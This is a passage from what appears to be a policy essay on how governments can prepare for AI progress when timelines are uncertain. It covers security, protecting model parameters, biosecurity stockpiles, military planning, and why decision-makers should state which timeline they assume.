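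Basic computer security is also worth having however AI develops. Hospitals and water companies need working backups, isolated control systems and well-tested patches because criminals already attack them. Better security also makes a leading model harder to steal, which matters to strategists who worry about a rival's lead. Rosen and Covino's first recommendation is to protect model parameters from theft and sabotage. DNA-order screening and masks are likewise useful however AI develops. Even the possibility of much faster military science justifies some spending now on looking for weaknesses in existing weapons and on early designs for alternatives.

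Governments need at least a rough date to decide how far to go beyond these first steps. They have to replace vulnerable encryption whatever the date, but the date determines how much disruption they should accept to finish sooner. A small stockpile of masks is easy to justify, but whether to store enough for a whole country for months depends on how likely an epidemic is before the masks expire. A navy can pay for submarine designs when a threat is only possible, but it needs much stronger evidence to scrap submarines that still work. A government that restricts a model's release should know what defenders will finish in the time gained.

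For measures like these, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to state which timeline they are assuming and to reassess as evidence accumulates. If the forecast changes, a navy can slow a building programme and a government can lift a restriction, though this may not restore lost trust. An attack on a rival's AI programme depends more on the forecast date than any other measure does, and the attacker cannot undo it if the forecast is wrong.
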